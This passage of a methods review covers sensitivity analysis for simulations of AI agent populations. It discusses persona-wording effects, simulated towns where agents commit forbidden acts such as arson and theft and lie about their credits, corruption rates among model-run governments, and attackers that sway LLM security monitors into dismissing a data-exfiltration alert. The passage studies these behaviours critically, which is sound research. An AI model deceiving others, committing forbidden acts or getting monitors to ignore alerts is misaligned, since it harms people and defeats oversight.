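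According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), the indices can be used only if the factors are independent of each other and the output is a single number. Factors can be dependent in simulations of AI agents, for instance if hostile operators tend to buy the models that reason most deeply. Francom and Nachtsheim recommend *Shapley values* for such cases. This method from game theory divides each interaction fairly among the factors involved, so the values always add up to the whole variance. In the market example, where the factors are independent, A's Shapley value would be 0.69 and D's would be 0.31.

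Variance is also a poor summary when the output is very skewed, as harm often is. If the researchers cared about proportional changes and analysed the logarithm of harm, the total-order index of D would fall from 0.42 to 0.18 with no change to the simulation. Francom and Nachtsheim describe an alternative, the delta index, which measures how far the whole distribution of the output shifts when a factor is fixed. The delta index is unaffected by taking logarithms, but it is harder to interpret.

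### Randomness between runs

So far, the same settings have always produced the same harm. Suppose now that the four numbers in the table are only averages, and that single runs scatter around them with a standard deviation of 40, which is a variance of 1,600. The total variance then splits into two parts:

V(Y) = V[E(Y | X)] + E[V(Y | X)]

X stands for all the factors together. The first part is the variance between the averages of different settings, which comes from the factors and is still 1,075. The second part is the average variance between runs with the same settings, which comes from the seeds and is 1,600. The total is 2,675, so the seeds account for about 60% of the variance between runs. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) describes treating the seed as one more input, with its own share of the variance.

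With one run per setting, the researchers would often see effects that aren't there. When A is low, raising D doesn't change the harm, but two single runs would differ by 60 or more about 29% of the time if the scatter follows a bell curve. When A is high, raising D adds 60 to the harm on average, but about one comparison in seven would show the harm falling.

The Sobol' indices go wrong more systematically. The estimate of a total-order index relies on pairs of runs that differ in one factor, but if the two runs also have different seeds, the factor gets the credit for the luck as well. These are the values the standard estimates would settle on, with a useless third factor added for comparison:

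| Index | True value | 1 seed per setting | Average of 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first-order | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| A, total-order | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| D, first-order | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| D, total-order | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Useless factor, total-order | 0 | 0.60 | 0.07 |

With only one seed per setting, a factor with no effect seems to matter a great deal, and wide gaps between first-order and total-order indices look like strong interactions. Researchers need more seeds per setting. Testing more settings would not help, because every new comparison would have the same problem.

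Saves and colleagues worked out how many with a standard formula:

n = (1.96 × s / e)²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs with the same settings, and e is the margin of error the researcher will accept at 95% confidence. Their outcome ran from 0 for extinction to 1 for coexistence, and they wanted to estimate each setting's average to within 0.1. In a pilot with five seeds per setting, the required number of seeds averaged 20.58, so they used 20. That number does not transfer to other simulations. In the noisy market, estimating average harm to within 10 units would take 62 seeds. With 20 seeds, the margin is about 17.5 units, too wide to reliably detect the 20 units of harm that a high adversarial share adds when reasoning is shallow.

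Hamis, Stratiev and Powathil (2019), in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models*, describe another way to choose the number of runs. The researcher makes 20 batches of n runs, all with the same settings, and calculates the probability that a random run from one batch gives a higher result than a random run from another, counting ties as half. Identical batches would give 0.5. The researcher increases n until the batches differ only slightly, which by convention means a probability of no more than 0.56. Hamis and colleagues warn against applying that threshold blindly.

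Some factors change how much results vary between random seeds without changing the average. For example, a simulated market might produce about 30 units of harm in every run. Under a new rule, it might produce none in most runs and 300 in one run out of ten. The average is the same, but a regulator would want to know about the runs with 300. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* therefore suggests a separate sensitivity analysis of the variance between seeds.

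### When no run goes wrong

Researchers may look for a rare event, such as a market collapse, and never see it. If n independent runs contain no collapse, the upper 95% bound on its probability is about 3/n. This is because, if each run collapses with probability p, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^n. The bound is the p at which this chance drops to 5%, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

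Twenty runs without a collapse are therefore compatible with a collapse probability of up to about 15%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 runs without a collapse, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes 30,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* quotes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and presents it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because none of their patients has yet been harmed.

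The n in the rule is the number of runs, not agents. Fifty agents in one market affect each other, so they are not fifty independent trials. Even a huge number of runs does little to lower the bound for any one setting if the runs are spread over many settings. If 81,920 runs over 4,096 randomly drawn settings produce no collapse, the average probability of collapse across the settings is very low, but each setting has had only 20 runs, so its own bound is still 15%.

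An upper bound on a risk is different from a best estimate of it. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire when used in later calculations. They prefer to combine the zero count with whatever else is known about the risk, and to state those prior beliefs openly.

### Cost and surrogate models

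The two lists and the k copies contain N(k + 2) settings in total. With six factors and N = 512, that is 4,096 settings, or 81,920 runs at 20 seeds each. This is an ordinary size for such an analysis. *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models* (Rohr and Nardini, 2025) also used N = 512, for ten factors in a simulation of tumour growth, and needed 6,144 settings.

Running a simulation 81,920 times is easy with scripted agents. But if each run has 50 language-model agents that each act 20 times, the analysis needs about 82 million model calls. At a tenth of a cent per call, that would cost about $82,000.

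Researchers can save money by screening first. Ten Morris paths over six factors take 70 settings, or 1,400 runs at 20 seeds, and the researchers can then drop any factor that has no effect. If each of the six factors has only two levels, there are 64 combinations. The researchers can run each one 20 times, for 1,280 runs, and calculate every index without sampling settings, but they would learn nothing about what happens between the two levels.

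A *surrogate model*, or emulator, reduces the number of simulation runs further. Researchers run the simulation at a modest number of settings, train a fast statistical model to predict the output from the factors, and then calculate the indices using that model, where an extra run takes almost no computing time. For the metal-strength model, Francom and Nachtsheim trained a surrogate on 1,000 runs and got the same indices as from two million direct runs. Saves and colleagues began with 50 settings per factor. At that rate, six factors would need 300 settings, or 6,000 runs with 20 seeds per setting.

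The metal-strength model is an easy case because it has no randomness. Norton, Bergman and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations*, point out that many statistical surrogates assume smooth behaviour and may fail where the simulation has jumps or tipping points. Populations of agents often have both randomness and abrupt changes of this kind. The neural network that Saves and colleagues trained on 13,000 runs predicted the outcome correctly 80.1% of the time. Randomness between runs would have limited even a perfect predictor to 89.6%. Most of the network's mistakes were near the boundary between the foxes surviving and dying out.

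Mistakes at the boundary are worrying because a small change in a factor has the largest effect there. The indices of 7.6% and 45.9% describe the neural network, and they apply to the simulation only as far as the network matches it. Researchers should test a surrogate on whole settings left out of its training data, not just on new seeds of old settings, and rerun the real simulation wherever a conclusion depends on a tipping point.

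### Categorical and nested factors

Many factors in a simulation of AI agents, such as the model family and the wording of a persona, are categories rather than numbers. Two model families have no midpoint, so a Morris step swaps one for the other. The Sobol' formulas still work because they only require the researcher to draw each category with some probability.

Nested factors, which exist only when another factor has a certain value, cause more trouble. For example, sampling temperature, which controls how random an agent's replies are, exists for language-model agents but not for scripted ones. (In the market example, by contrast, D always exists but has no effect when A is low.) The standard Sobol' design would require researchers to invent temperatures for scripted agents, and these values would distort the indices.

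*Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (Pianet, Lesquoy and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem in a simulation of wheat farming. A farmer fertilises up to three times, and the third dose exists only if there is a third application, as in a quarter of the 5,000 settings. The paper uses a measure that compares the settings in pairs and checks whether similar decisions lead to similar outcomes. Two settings count as identical on the third dose if neither has one, and as completely different if only one does.

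For wheat yield, this ranked the third dose last, with 8.7% of the total dependence between decisions and yield, behind 20.6% for the second dose and 19.0% for the first. Pianet and colleagues then corrected for how often farmers apply each dose, and the third dose rose to the top with 28.0%, ahead of 16.1% for the second and 6.6% for the first. The uncorrected figures measure how much a dose matters across all farmers, while the corrected ones measure how much it matters among the farmers who use it. A collusion strategy that only a few simulated sellers can use might also rank low because it is rare, and still be very harmful where it occurs.

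The correction magnifies errors because it divides each factor's figure by the square of the probability that the factor exists. Before the shares are rescaled to add up to 100%, this multiplies the third dose's figure, along with any error in it, by 16, and the first dose's by less than 2. With only one or two nested factors, it is simpler to run a separate analysis for each branch, for example one for scripted agents and one for language-model agents.

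### Choosing the ranges

A factor's sensitivity indices depend on the ranges and probabilities that the researcher chose for all the factors. If the adversarial share in the market example were high in only 5% of settings instead of half, the first-order index of D would fall from 0.21 to 0.01, and its total-order index from 0.42 to 0.27. If the share were always high, D would explain all of the variance.

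In a similar case, Saves and colleagues first let hunting zones cover anything from 0 to 100% of the grassland, and this factor explained 25.7% of the variance in a linear analysis. Most of those runs ended in extinction. To study coexistence, they narrowed the range to 0–30% and narrowed two other ranges as well, and the share of variance explained by hunting zones fell to 3.0%. Both figures are correct for the ranges used, but neither is very informative about hunting without those ranges.

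Researchers often choose ranges for convenience. Rohr and Nardini varied every factor from half its baseline value to double, "for simplicity". That is reasonable for exploring a simulation, but an analysis meant to inform rules should use the range of values that are plausible in the target system. If the baseline share of hostile agents is 1%, but the share in a real market could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, a range of 0.5% to 2% is far too narrow, and the resulting index will understate that share's importance.

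### Varying the structure of the model

*Parametric* sensitivity analysis, which includes all the methods described so far, changes numbers and options that the simulation already has. *Structural* sensitivity analysis changes the simulation's rules, such as who moves first, who can see whose offers, or whether an agent can leave the market.

Changing a simulation's structure can affect the results more than changing any numerical parameter. For the two scripted agents that copy each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the order of moves alone determined the cooperation rate. A researcher who kept the moves simultaneous and varied the payoffs would have found no effect, because neither script uses the payoffs, and might have reported that the 50% cooperation rate was robust.

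The simplest way to include a model's structure in a sensitivity analysis is to make it a switch, a categorical factor whose levels are different versions of the model. Choices about the analysis can also be switches. *Is VARS more intuitive and efficient than Sobol' indices?* (2020), which compares two ways of estimating total-order indices, uses a switch with three levels to choose how to score their accuracy. Puy and colleagues would also examine how a model's makers framed the problem, since the model depends on that too. Sensitivity auditing is the method for examining this framing.

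A switch needs a probability for each version, and there is usually no good way to choose these probabilities. In Zhu and Chang's hotel market, the guardrails lowered welfare with one scripted seller and raised it with the other. Weighting the two sellers equally gives an average effect of −2.9 units, which doesn't describe the effect with either seller. Reporting the result for each seller separately is more useful.

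## Varying the agent type

The agent type is a categorical factor with several layers. The top layer is the kind of program, for example scripted or language-model. A language-model agent also has a model family, such as GPT, Claude or Qwen, and a training history. Two models from one family can differ in size, safety training, and whether they reason before they answer. The next layer is the persona, the part of the prompt that gives the agent its goals and character. The last layer is the wording of the persona, which can have a very large effect even though it looks like the least important layer.

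### Rewording a persona

Ye and colleagues had found that changing only a persona's layout could shift cooperation by up to 76 points. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) then compared this effect across model families and measured what happens to it when agents interact. The persona was again a strategic player, written as two sentences of prose, as four bullet points, or as a table with a label before each phrase. For each version, two agents with that same version played the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma 30 times.

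With GPT-5.2, the cooperation rate was 98.2% with the prose instructions and 23.0% with the bulleted ones, a difference of 75.2 percentage points (95% CI 62.0 to 88.3). Both versions told the agents to maximise their payoff, but the agents earned 1.48 points less per round with the bullets. Two steady cooperators each earn 3 points per round in this game.

The prose and the bullets don't have exactly the same words, so one might blame the words rather than the layout. But the table contains the same four phrases as the bullets, and with the table GPT-5.2 cooperated 97% of the time. These are the changes in cooperation, in percentage points:

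| Change of wording | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose to bullets | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Prose to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Bullets to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

The largest shift between wordings ranges from 7.7 points in DeepSeek to 77.7 in Claude. Which wordings produce similar results also depends on the model. The table gives results similar to the prose in GPT-5.2, but similar to the bullets in Gemini. A researcher who tested GPT-5.2 with only the prose and the table would have concluded that the wording makes no difference.

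Other changes to the prompt mattered less. Describing the game in moral terms raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points, and changing how the prompt displayed earlier rounds moved it by at most 6.2 points. The number of malformed replies is worth checking, because the program counts a reply as a defection if it can't be read after one retry. A wording that produced more malformed replies would therefore make agents appear less cooperative. This probably doesn't explain a gap of 75 points, but it could affect the small ones.

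Prompt wording is part of the population mix in a simulation of deployed AI agents, because real operators write their own prompts. If every agent gets the same wording, the simulation represents a market where every operator uses the same prompt. Ye and colleagues always gave both players the same version of the prompt, so their results don't cover games between an agent prompted in prose and one prompted in bullet points.

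### How interaction changes the effect

Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed the size of these shifts. Ye and colleagues also had each model play four scripted opponents: one copies the last move, one chooses at random, one always cooperates and one always defects. They then compared the effect of a rewording in the two settings:

S_fixed = ¼ Σ_o |change in cooperation against scripted opponent o|

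S_LLM = |change in cooperation when two language-model agents play each other|

A = S_LLM − S_fixed

If A is positive, interaction amplifies the effect of the rewording. If A is negative, interaction reduces it.

Two simple scripts show how amplification can happen. The first script cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The second differs only in that it defects in the first round. Against the random player, the constant cooperator and the constant defector, the second script cooperates in one round fewer out of ten, a shift of 10 points. Against the copying opponent, it alternates between defecting and cooperating, so its cooperation falls from 100% to 50%. S_fixed is the average of these four shifts, which is 20 points. But when two agents with the second script meet, they copy each other's defections in every round after the first. Cooperation falls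 from 100% to 0%, a shift of 100 points, so A is +80 points.

For the change from prose to bullets, interaction amplified the effect in three model families and reduced it in the fourth (all figures are percentage points):

| Model | S_fixed | S_LLM | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | +48.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | +46.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | +28.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | −8.8 |

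The pattern changes with the rewording, so "amplifying models" would be the wrong label for the first three. Going from prose to the table moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 58.9 points against the scripted opponents but by only 1.2 points between two GPT-5.2 agents. Claude's shift also shrank, from 42.9 points to 14.3. This may be because two agents that both start by cooperating never find out how the other would respond to a defection, so a difference in that response stays hidden. Effects measured in single-agent tests can therefore grow in a population, and even large ones can vanish.

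The measure has a flaw in its internal validity. The prompt describes the opponent as following a fixed, unknown policy in the scripted games, but as another model with the same prompt framing in the other games. An agent might cooperate more because it believes it is playing a copy of itself, and A would include that increase in the effect of interaction. Using the same description in both settings would fix this.

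### From individual choices to a network

In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues simulated a social network with 100 agents over 15 rounds. Each agent had a fixed stance on whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strongly. When active, it saw recent posts from its neighbours and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. Each agent's persona was either a bulleted list that gave the stance as a number with a key, or prose that gave it in words.

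Echo chambers are networks in which people mostly interact with others who agree with them. Ye and colleagues measured this partly by *stance assortativity*, which is 0 if agents interact regardless of stance and 1 if they interact only with their own stance group. For GPT-5.2, prose wording lowered assortativity by 0.194. The agents chose the same kind of action under both wordings 99.7% of the time but directed it at the same author only 55.1% of the time. Targets would probably also differ somewhat between two runs with identical wording, so the change in wording may not explain all of the difference.

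Prose reduced the share of interactions within a stance group by 5.1 percentage points in GPT-5.2 and 2.3 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, but raised it by 1.0 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.2 in DeepSeek V4 Flash. Raising the chance that an agent is active in a round from 0.3 to 0.5 increased assortativity in all four models, by between 0.068 and 0.108. The finding about activity therefore has support from four model families, but any effect of prose would have to be reported separately for each family. Neither result measures persuasion, because no agent could change its stance.

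A persona's content can affect results as well as its wording. In *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Michailidis and Santos (2026) ran a Twitter-like network of 500 gpt-4o-mini agents with personas from an American election survey. With full personas, almost no agent followed anyone from the other party, whereas studies of real Twitter users put such links at 20–33%. They then removed the lists of people and groups that each agent loved or hated, and then the statement of party identity. Links between the parties increased significantly when they cut these statements from the agents' private instructions, but not when they cut them only from the public biographies.

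They conclude that the models treat descriptions of a person as instructions. This is a defect in a simulated voter, but a deployed purchasing agent is supposed to obey its prompt, so the same behaviour may be realistic there, provided the simulated prompt resembles the one operators use.

### Five simulated towns

These experiments are short. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran agents for 15 days in five simulated towns built by their company, Emergence AI. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. Each town had ten agents with different roles, such as scientist or conflict mediator, and more than 120 tools, including ones for stealing, punching and arson, which the rules forbade. Agents could pass laws by a 70% vote, and an agent died if its energy ran out.

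| Town | Alive at the end | Forbidden acts, share of all actions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | Stable, with 58 proposals and 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | Crime kept accumulating to the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | All dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | Nobody voted, and activity stopped mid-run |
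| Mixed | 3 of 10 | about 1.4% | Many votes but little agreement |

The order of the models depends on the measure, although the Fortune article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) presented the results as a ranking. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies, with 18 cases of agents begging for credits while falsely claiming to have none or almost none. The Grok town had four confirmed lies, though its agents had much less time to lie.

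Akkil and colleagues say they make no statistical claim about rankings. Each town's figures come from one run, which they chose as representative. They ran every configuration "several times" and report the same broad outcome each time, but they don't give the number of runs. If there were five, and all five Grok towns died out, a Grok town's chance of surviving could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

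If the repeats were as consistent as reported, luck is a poor explanation for a gap as large as ten survivors against none, and we can conclude that changing only the model can change how such a town ends. The evidence for the exact crime rates, and for the order of towns with similar results, is much weaker.

The conclusion also covers only one set of prompts. The prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore an agent's "influence", then added that physical violence is criminal. The conflict mediator's role description recommended physical confrontations. Models may differ mainly in how they resolve these contradictory instructions, and another wording might produce different gaps between them. The models were also cheaper versions rather than each company's best, and the Grok agents used a version without reasoning.

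### Mixed and uniform populations

The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. If each agent had fared as its family did in a uniform town, the five Claude and Gemini agents would have survived, but only three of the ten agents did. The crime rate was 1.4%, lower than the roughly 2.3% predicted by weighting each family's rate in its uniform town by its share of the actions in the mixed town.

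Akkil and colleagues attribute such differences to *normative drift*, the idea that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the population around it. The Grok agents' rate of forbidden actions was 4.6% when they were alone and 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the law-abiding majority caused this drop. Gemini's rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%.

However, the comparison changes the roles along with the population. The Grok town's rate covers all ten roles, including the conflict mediator, but in the mixed town Grok had only three: the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. Roles or individual histories seem to matter a good deal, since the three Gemini agents in the mixed town had rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%. Akkil and colleagues reply that one role, the risk researcher, had a rate of 3.6% with Grok in the uniform town and 0.07% with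 Claude in the mixed one. That supports an effect of the model, but it doesn't separate how the other agents affected Grok from how its roles did. To do that, they would have to compare the same model in the same role in both towns.

The evidence that Claude drifted is even weaker. It consists of three acts by one agent, Kade. On day 10, after a Gemini agent had burned down Kade's home, Kade threatened that agent and stole from it twice. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town and 1,826 in the Claude town. If the underlying rate of such acts had been the same in both towns, Kade would still have had about a one in four chance of committing none in the Claude town. But the episode does illustrate interference, because an agent that retaliates only when its home is burned down will look harmless if no other agent commits arson.

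### Does the model matter more than the institution?

Akkil and colleagues kept the rules the same in every town, so they could not compare the effect of the model with the effect of the rules. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) varied both. Their agents played the institutions of a government, such as a treasury or a parliament, under three stylised regimes. The "communist" regime concentrates executive power, the "socialist" one has an elected parliament and formal roles for labour organisations, and the "federal" one separates the branches of government. A language model judged each run in segments, and a run counted as a governance failure if any segment contained sufficiently serious corruption.

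| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the governance structure drives the outcomes more than the model does, as long as the model is below saturation. They treat the 4B model as saturated, because it had the maximum rate on all three of their measures in every regime. First-order indices for the failure rates above provide a test of the claim:

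| Models included | Regime | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini and Claude | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Those two, Qwen 0.8B and Qwen 2B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| All except Qwen 4B | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.24 |

The claim that institutions matter more than models holds for gpt-5-mini and Claude but reverses when the smaller Qwen models are included. Both results are correct for the models they cover, but a general claim needs evidence from more than two models.

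Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru suggest that capable models overwhelm the institutions. This fits poorly with their results, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed much less often than a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, despite being far more capable. Within the Qwen family, the 9B model committed severe corruption in 50% of socialist runs, compared with 100% for the 4B model.

The rates are also uncertain. Each is based on 8 to 12 runs, so the 30% for gpt-5-mini has a 95% confidence interval from 6.7% to 65.2%. The judge agreed fairly well with human readers on 200 segments, but each run had roughly 150 segments, and one failed segment was enough to fail the run. If the judge wrongly failed 1% of clean segments, nearly four in five clean runs would count as failures. The required severity and confidence scores reduce this risk, but the human check did not cover whole runs.

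Finally, the regimes differ in their institutions, number of agents and economic systems, so the results can't show which feature protects against corruption. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru also acknowledge that all the runs in their main results used one simulation framework, and that the finding may be partly due to how its game master, the program that resolves events, handles interactions. They repeated the experiment without the political labels, but only with gpt-5-mini. Their results are a good reason to vary the institution in any study that compares models, but they aren't enough to determine which institution is safer.

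### Choosing which types to include

Researchers should choose agent types to reflect the target system, based on which models operators could plausibly use, with what instructions and in what proportions. A scripted type is also useful because anyone can read its rules. Researchers should test several wordings with every model family, since a wording's effect in one family doesn't predict its effect in another. With four families and three wordings, 30 runs of each combination come to 360 runs, which is feasible for a short game. Researchers should report the results for each family and wording separately.

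Models from one family are not independent checks, because they tend to share training data and methods, and so probably share quirks. Four of the six models in the corruption study are from the Qwen family, so the study covers only three families. By a standard formula, if the errors of n models have an average correlation of ρ, the models' average is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. For four models with a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2 independent models. Models from the same family are still useful for studying the effect of size, and they are the right choice if the real market runs on one family.

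A uniform population shows how a model behaves among copies of itself, which matters if one company supplies most of the agents. Mixed populations need their own runs because an agent's behavior can depend on which models the other agents use, an effect called interference. The models should swap roles between runs so that no family always has the violent ones. Testing every mixture is impractical because ten agents can be divided among four families in 286 ways, even before assigning roles. A practical choice is to run the mix expected in deployment, then raise and lower each family's share in turn to see whether the result changes.

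## Varying the adversarial share

The adversarial share is the fraction of agents in a population that work against the others or against the rules. Researchers vary it to learn how many such agents a market or an institution can withstand. They run the same simulation at a series of shares, such as 0%, 5%, 10% and upwards, with many seeds at each, and record how the outcome changes.

If harm rises steadily with the adversarial share, a few settings are enough to plot the relationship. When agents copy each other, however, harm may stay low up to some share and then jump because the whole population switches. A coarse sweep might find low harm at 5% and high harm at 25% without showing where the jump is. Researchers then try 15%, followed by 10% or 20% depending on the result, and keep halving the gap until it is small enough. Runs at the same share produce different results near the jump,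 so a common convention is to define the tipping share as the one at which half the runs switch.

### Committed minorities

Most of this research uses a *committed minority*, a group of agents that always promote one option whatever the others do. The idea comes from models of how opinions spread among people. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) credits Serge Galam and Frans Jacobs with the first quantitative study of it. In the 2011 paper's model, the committed minority holds opinion A and everyone else starts with opinion B. At each step, a random agent voices one of its opinions to a random listener. If the listener lacks that opinion, it adds it and holds both. If the listener already has it, speaker and listener both drop the other opinion.

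Xie and colleagues found a threshold at about 10%. Below it, the time until everyone holds A grows exponentially with population size, so if 100 agents need a thousand rounds, 200 agents need about a million. Above it, the time grows only logarithmically. A finite population always switches eventually, but below the threshold a large one takes so long that in practice it never does.

*Opinion dynamics* models like this one are sensitive to small changes in the rules. *Opinion Dynamics and Influencing on Random Geometric Graphs* (2014) gives a threshold of 7.2% for a variant in which only the listener updates. The algebra for this variant is short enough to show where a threshold comes from. Let q be the committed share, and x the fraction of all statements that are A once the population has settled. Balancing the agents that gain and lose each opinion gives either x = 1, where everyone holds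 A, or

x² − (1 + q)x/2 + q = 0

With q = 5%, the solutions are x = 0.125 and x = 0.4. A population that starts at B climbs to 0.125 and stays there, and it would reach 1 only if pushed beyond 0.4. As q rises, the two solutions move closer together until they meet at about 0.27, when q = 7 − 4√3, or about 7.18%. For larger q, neither solution exists and the population climbs all the way to 1. A tiny increase in the committed share past this threshold therefore takes A from about a quarter of all statements to all of them.

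Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with language-model agents. Random pairs of agents each choose the letter Q or M, and both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists its most recent rounds. The population starts in full agreement on one letter, and then a committed minority arrives that always plays the other. From a blank start, every model's population settles on one of the letters more often than the other, and this favoured letter is usually harder to overturn:

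| Model | Agents | Needed to overturn the favoured letter | Needed to overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The threshold of zero means that Llama 3.1 agents abandon the weaker letter with no attacker present. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people that found a threshold of 25%.

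The two ends of the often-headlined range, 2% and 67%, come from populations that differ in more than the model. The Llama 3 population had twice as many agents as the Llama 2 population, its agents remembered three rounds instead of five, and its figures are based on 3 runs rather than 10. One agent in 48 is also the smallest minority possible, so the sweep can't show whether the true threshold is 2% or far lower. Comparing letters within one model is cleaner, and there the threshold moves from 12.5% to 2% when only the letter the attackers promote changes.

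### Forecasting an attack before it happens

A sweep normally requires running the attacks, but Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, tried to predict the result from a population's behaviour before any attack. Their agents are 12 copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, acting as security monitors. All see the same alert, about a transfer of data to an outside backup service, and choose whether to escalate or dismiss it. Agents meet in random pairs, 12 pairs per round, and each remembers its last five encounters. Under the scoring in the prompt, an agent gains 100 points for matching its partner and loses 50 for differing. After 15 rounds, k agents are replaced by attackers that always dismiss the alert.

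The forecast takes four steps.

1. Measure the response curve g(d) while every agent is honest. Here d is the number of dismissals among the five partner choices an agent remembers, and g(d) is the average probability that it then dismisses the alert. The main forecasts use the honest rounds of 12 runs. For a closely related alert, the curve rises from 0.21 when d is 0 to 0.66 when d is 5.
2. Work out how often an honest agent would see a dismissal during an attack. If honest agents dismiss at rate m and attackers always do, the rate among all N agents is φ = ((N − k)m + k)/N.
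3. Treat the five remembered choices as independent draws at that rate, and average g(d) over the possible values of d. This gives the rate at which honest agents would respond: F(m) = Σ_d C(5, d) φ^d (1 − φ)^(5−d) g(d).
4. Find the *fixed point*, the rate m for which F(m) = m.

The fixed point matters because the honest agents also influence each other. Without attackers, they dismiss the alert about 54% of the time. If eight honest agents kept doing so alongside four attackers, agents would see dismissals (8 × 0.54 + 4)/12 = 69% of the time. The honest agents respond by dismissing more often, which raises that share further. The process settles when honest agents dismiss 65% of the time and see dismissals 77% of the time.

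| Attackers out of 12 | Forecast dismissal rate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.685 |

(The formula in step 2 counts an agent as its own possible partner. Leaving it out raises each forecast by about 0.01 or less.)

Magistrali and Shani recorded these forecasts, and the rule for scoring them, in the project's archive before running the three attacks. This prevents a researcher from adjusting the model until it fits the results, which is easy to do without noticing when a model has several optional parts. The protection is weaker than it sounds, because they had already used results from attacks with 1, 3 and 6 attackers to choose the type of model. They also don't claim to have registered the forecasts with anyone outside the project.

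The scoring rule was also lenient. It required two of the three measurements to fall within 0.05 of the forecast, and guessing 0.65 every time would have passed. The average error is more informative. It was 0.006 for the forecasts, 0.029 for the constant guess, and 0.018 for linear interpolation between the attacks already seen. The forecasts were more accurate than the interpolation even though they used no data from real attacks, which is decent evidence that a calm population's behaviour contains information about its response to an attack.

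The match is close partly by luck. Magistrali and Shani found that two errors in the model had partly cancelled out. When they repeated the four-attacker case on different hardware and serving software, the rate was 0.633 instead of 0.658. Ten further tests, with up to 48 agents, all came within 0.05 of the forecasts, but every attacked population dismissed less than predicted.

The method did much worse on the related alert. It forecast a rate of 0.43 for the last three rounds of a short attack and 0.48 for those of a long one, but the measured rates were 0.58 and 0.60. One likely reason is that a calm population rarely produces the situations that an attack creates. Agents surrounded by attackers often remember five dismissals in a row, but the value of g(5) for that alert came from only 11 decisions.

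The findings so far come from one small model and one family of tasks, with a prompt that rewards conformity. Magistrali and Shani wanted to test other models, but two Qwen models, Phi-4 and a small Gemma model failed the screening. These models dismissed nearly every alert either almost always or almost never, so there was no range of responses from which to build a curve. None of them went through an attack, so the screening doesn't show that they would resist one.

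### Leaning or tipping

In Magistrali and Shani's populations, the dismissal rate rises gradually with the number of attackers, from 0.54 with none to 0.61 with two, 0.66 with four and 0.68 with five. There is no jump because the agents don't respond strongly enough to each other. When an agent's partners start dismissing one percentage point more often, the agent dismisses more often too, but by less than a point. Each further round of copying adds less than the one before, and the rate settles at a new level. If agents responded by more than one point per point at some dismissal rates, copying could amplify the shift, and the population could have two stable levels with a tipping point between them.

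On the fitted curve, the response is at most 0.904 points per point. This is only slightly below 1, and the 95% interval, from 0.783 to 1.021, includes 1. Magistrali and Shani also calculate that lowering the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 0.5, which makes the agents less random, would raise the figure to 1.026. They ran no populations at 0.5, but temperature is an ordinary setting that an operator might change without much thought.

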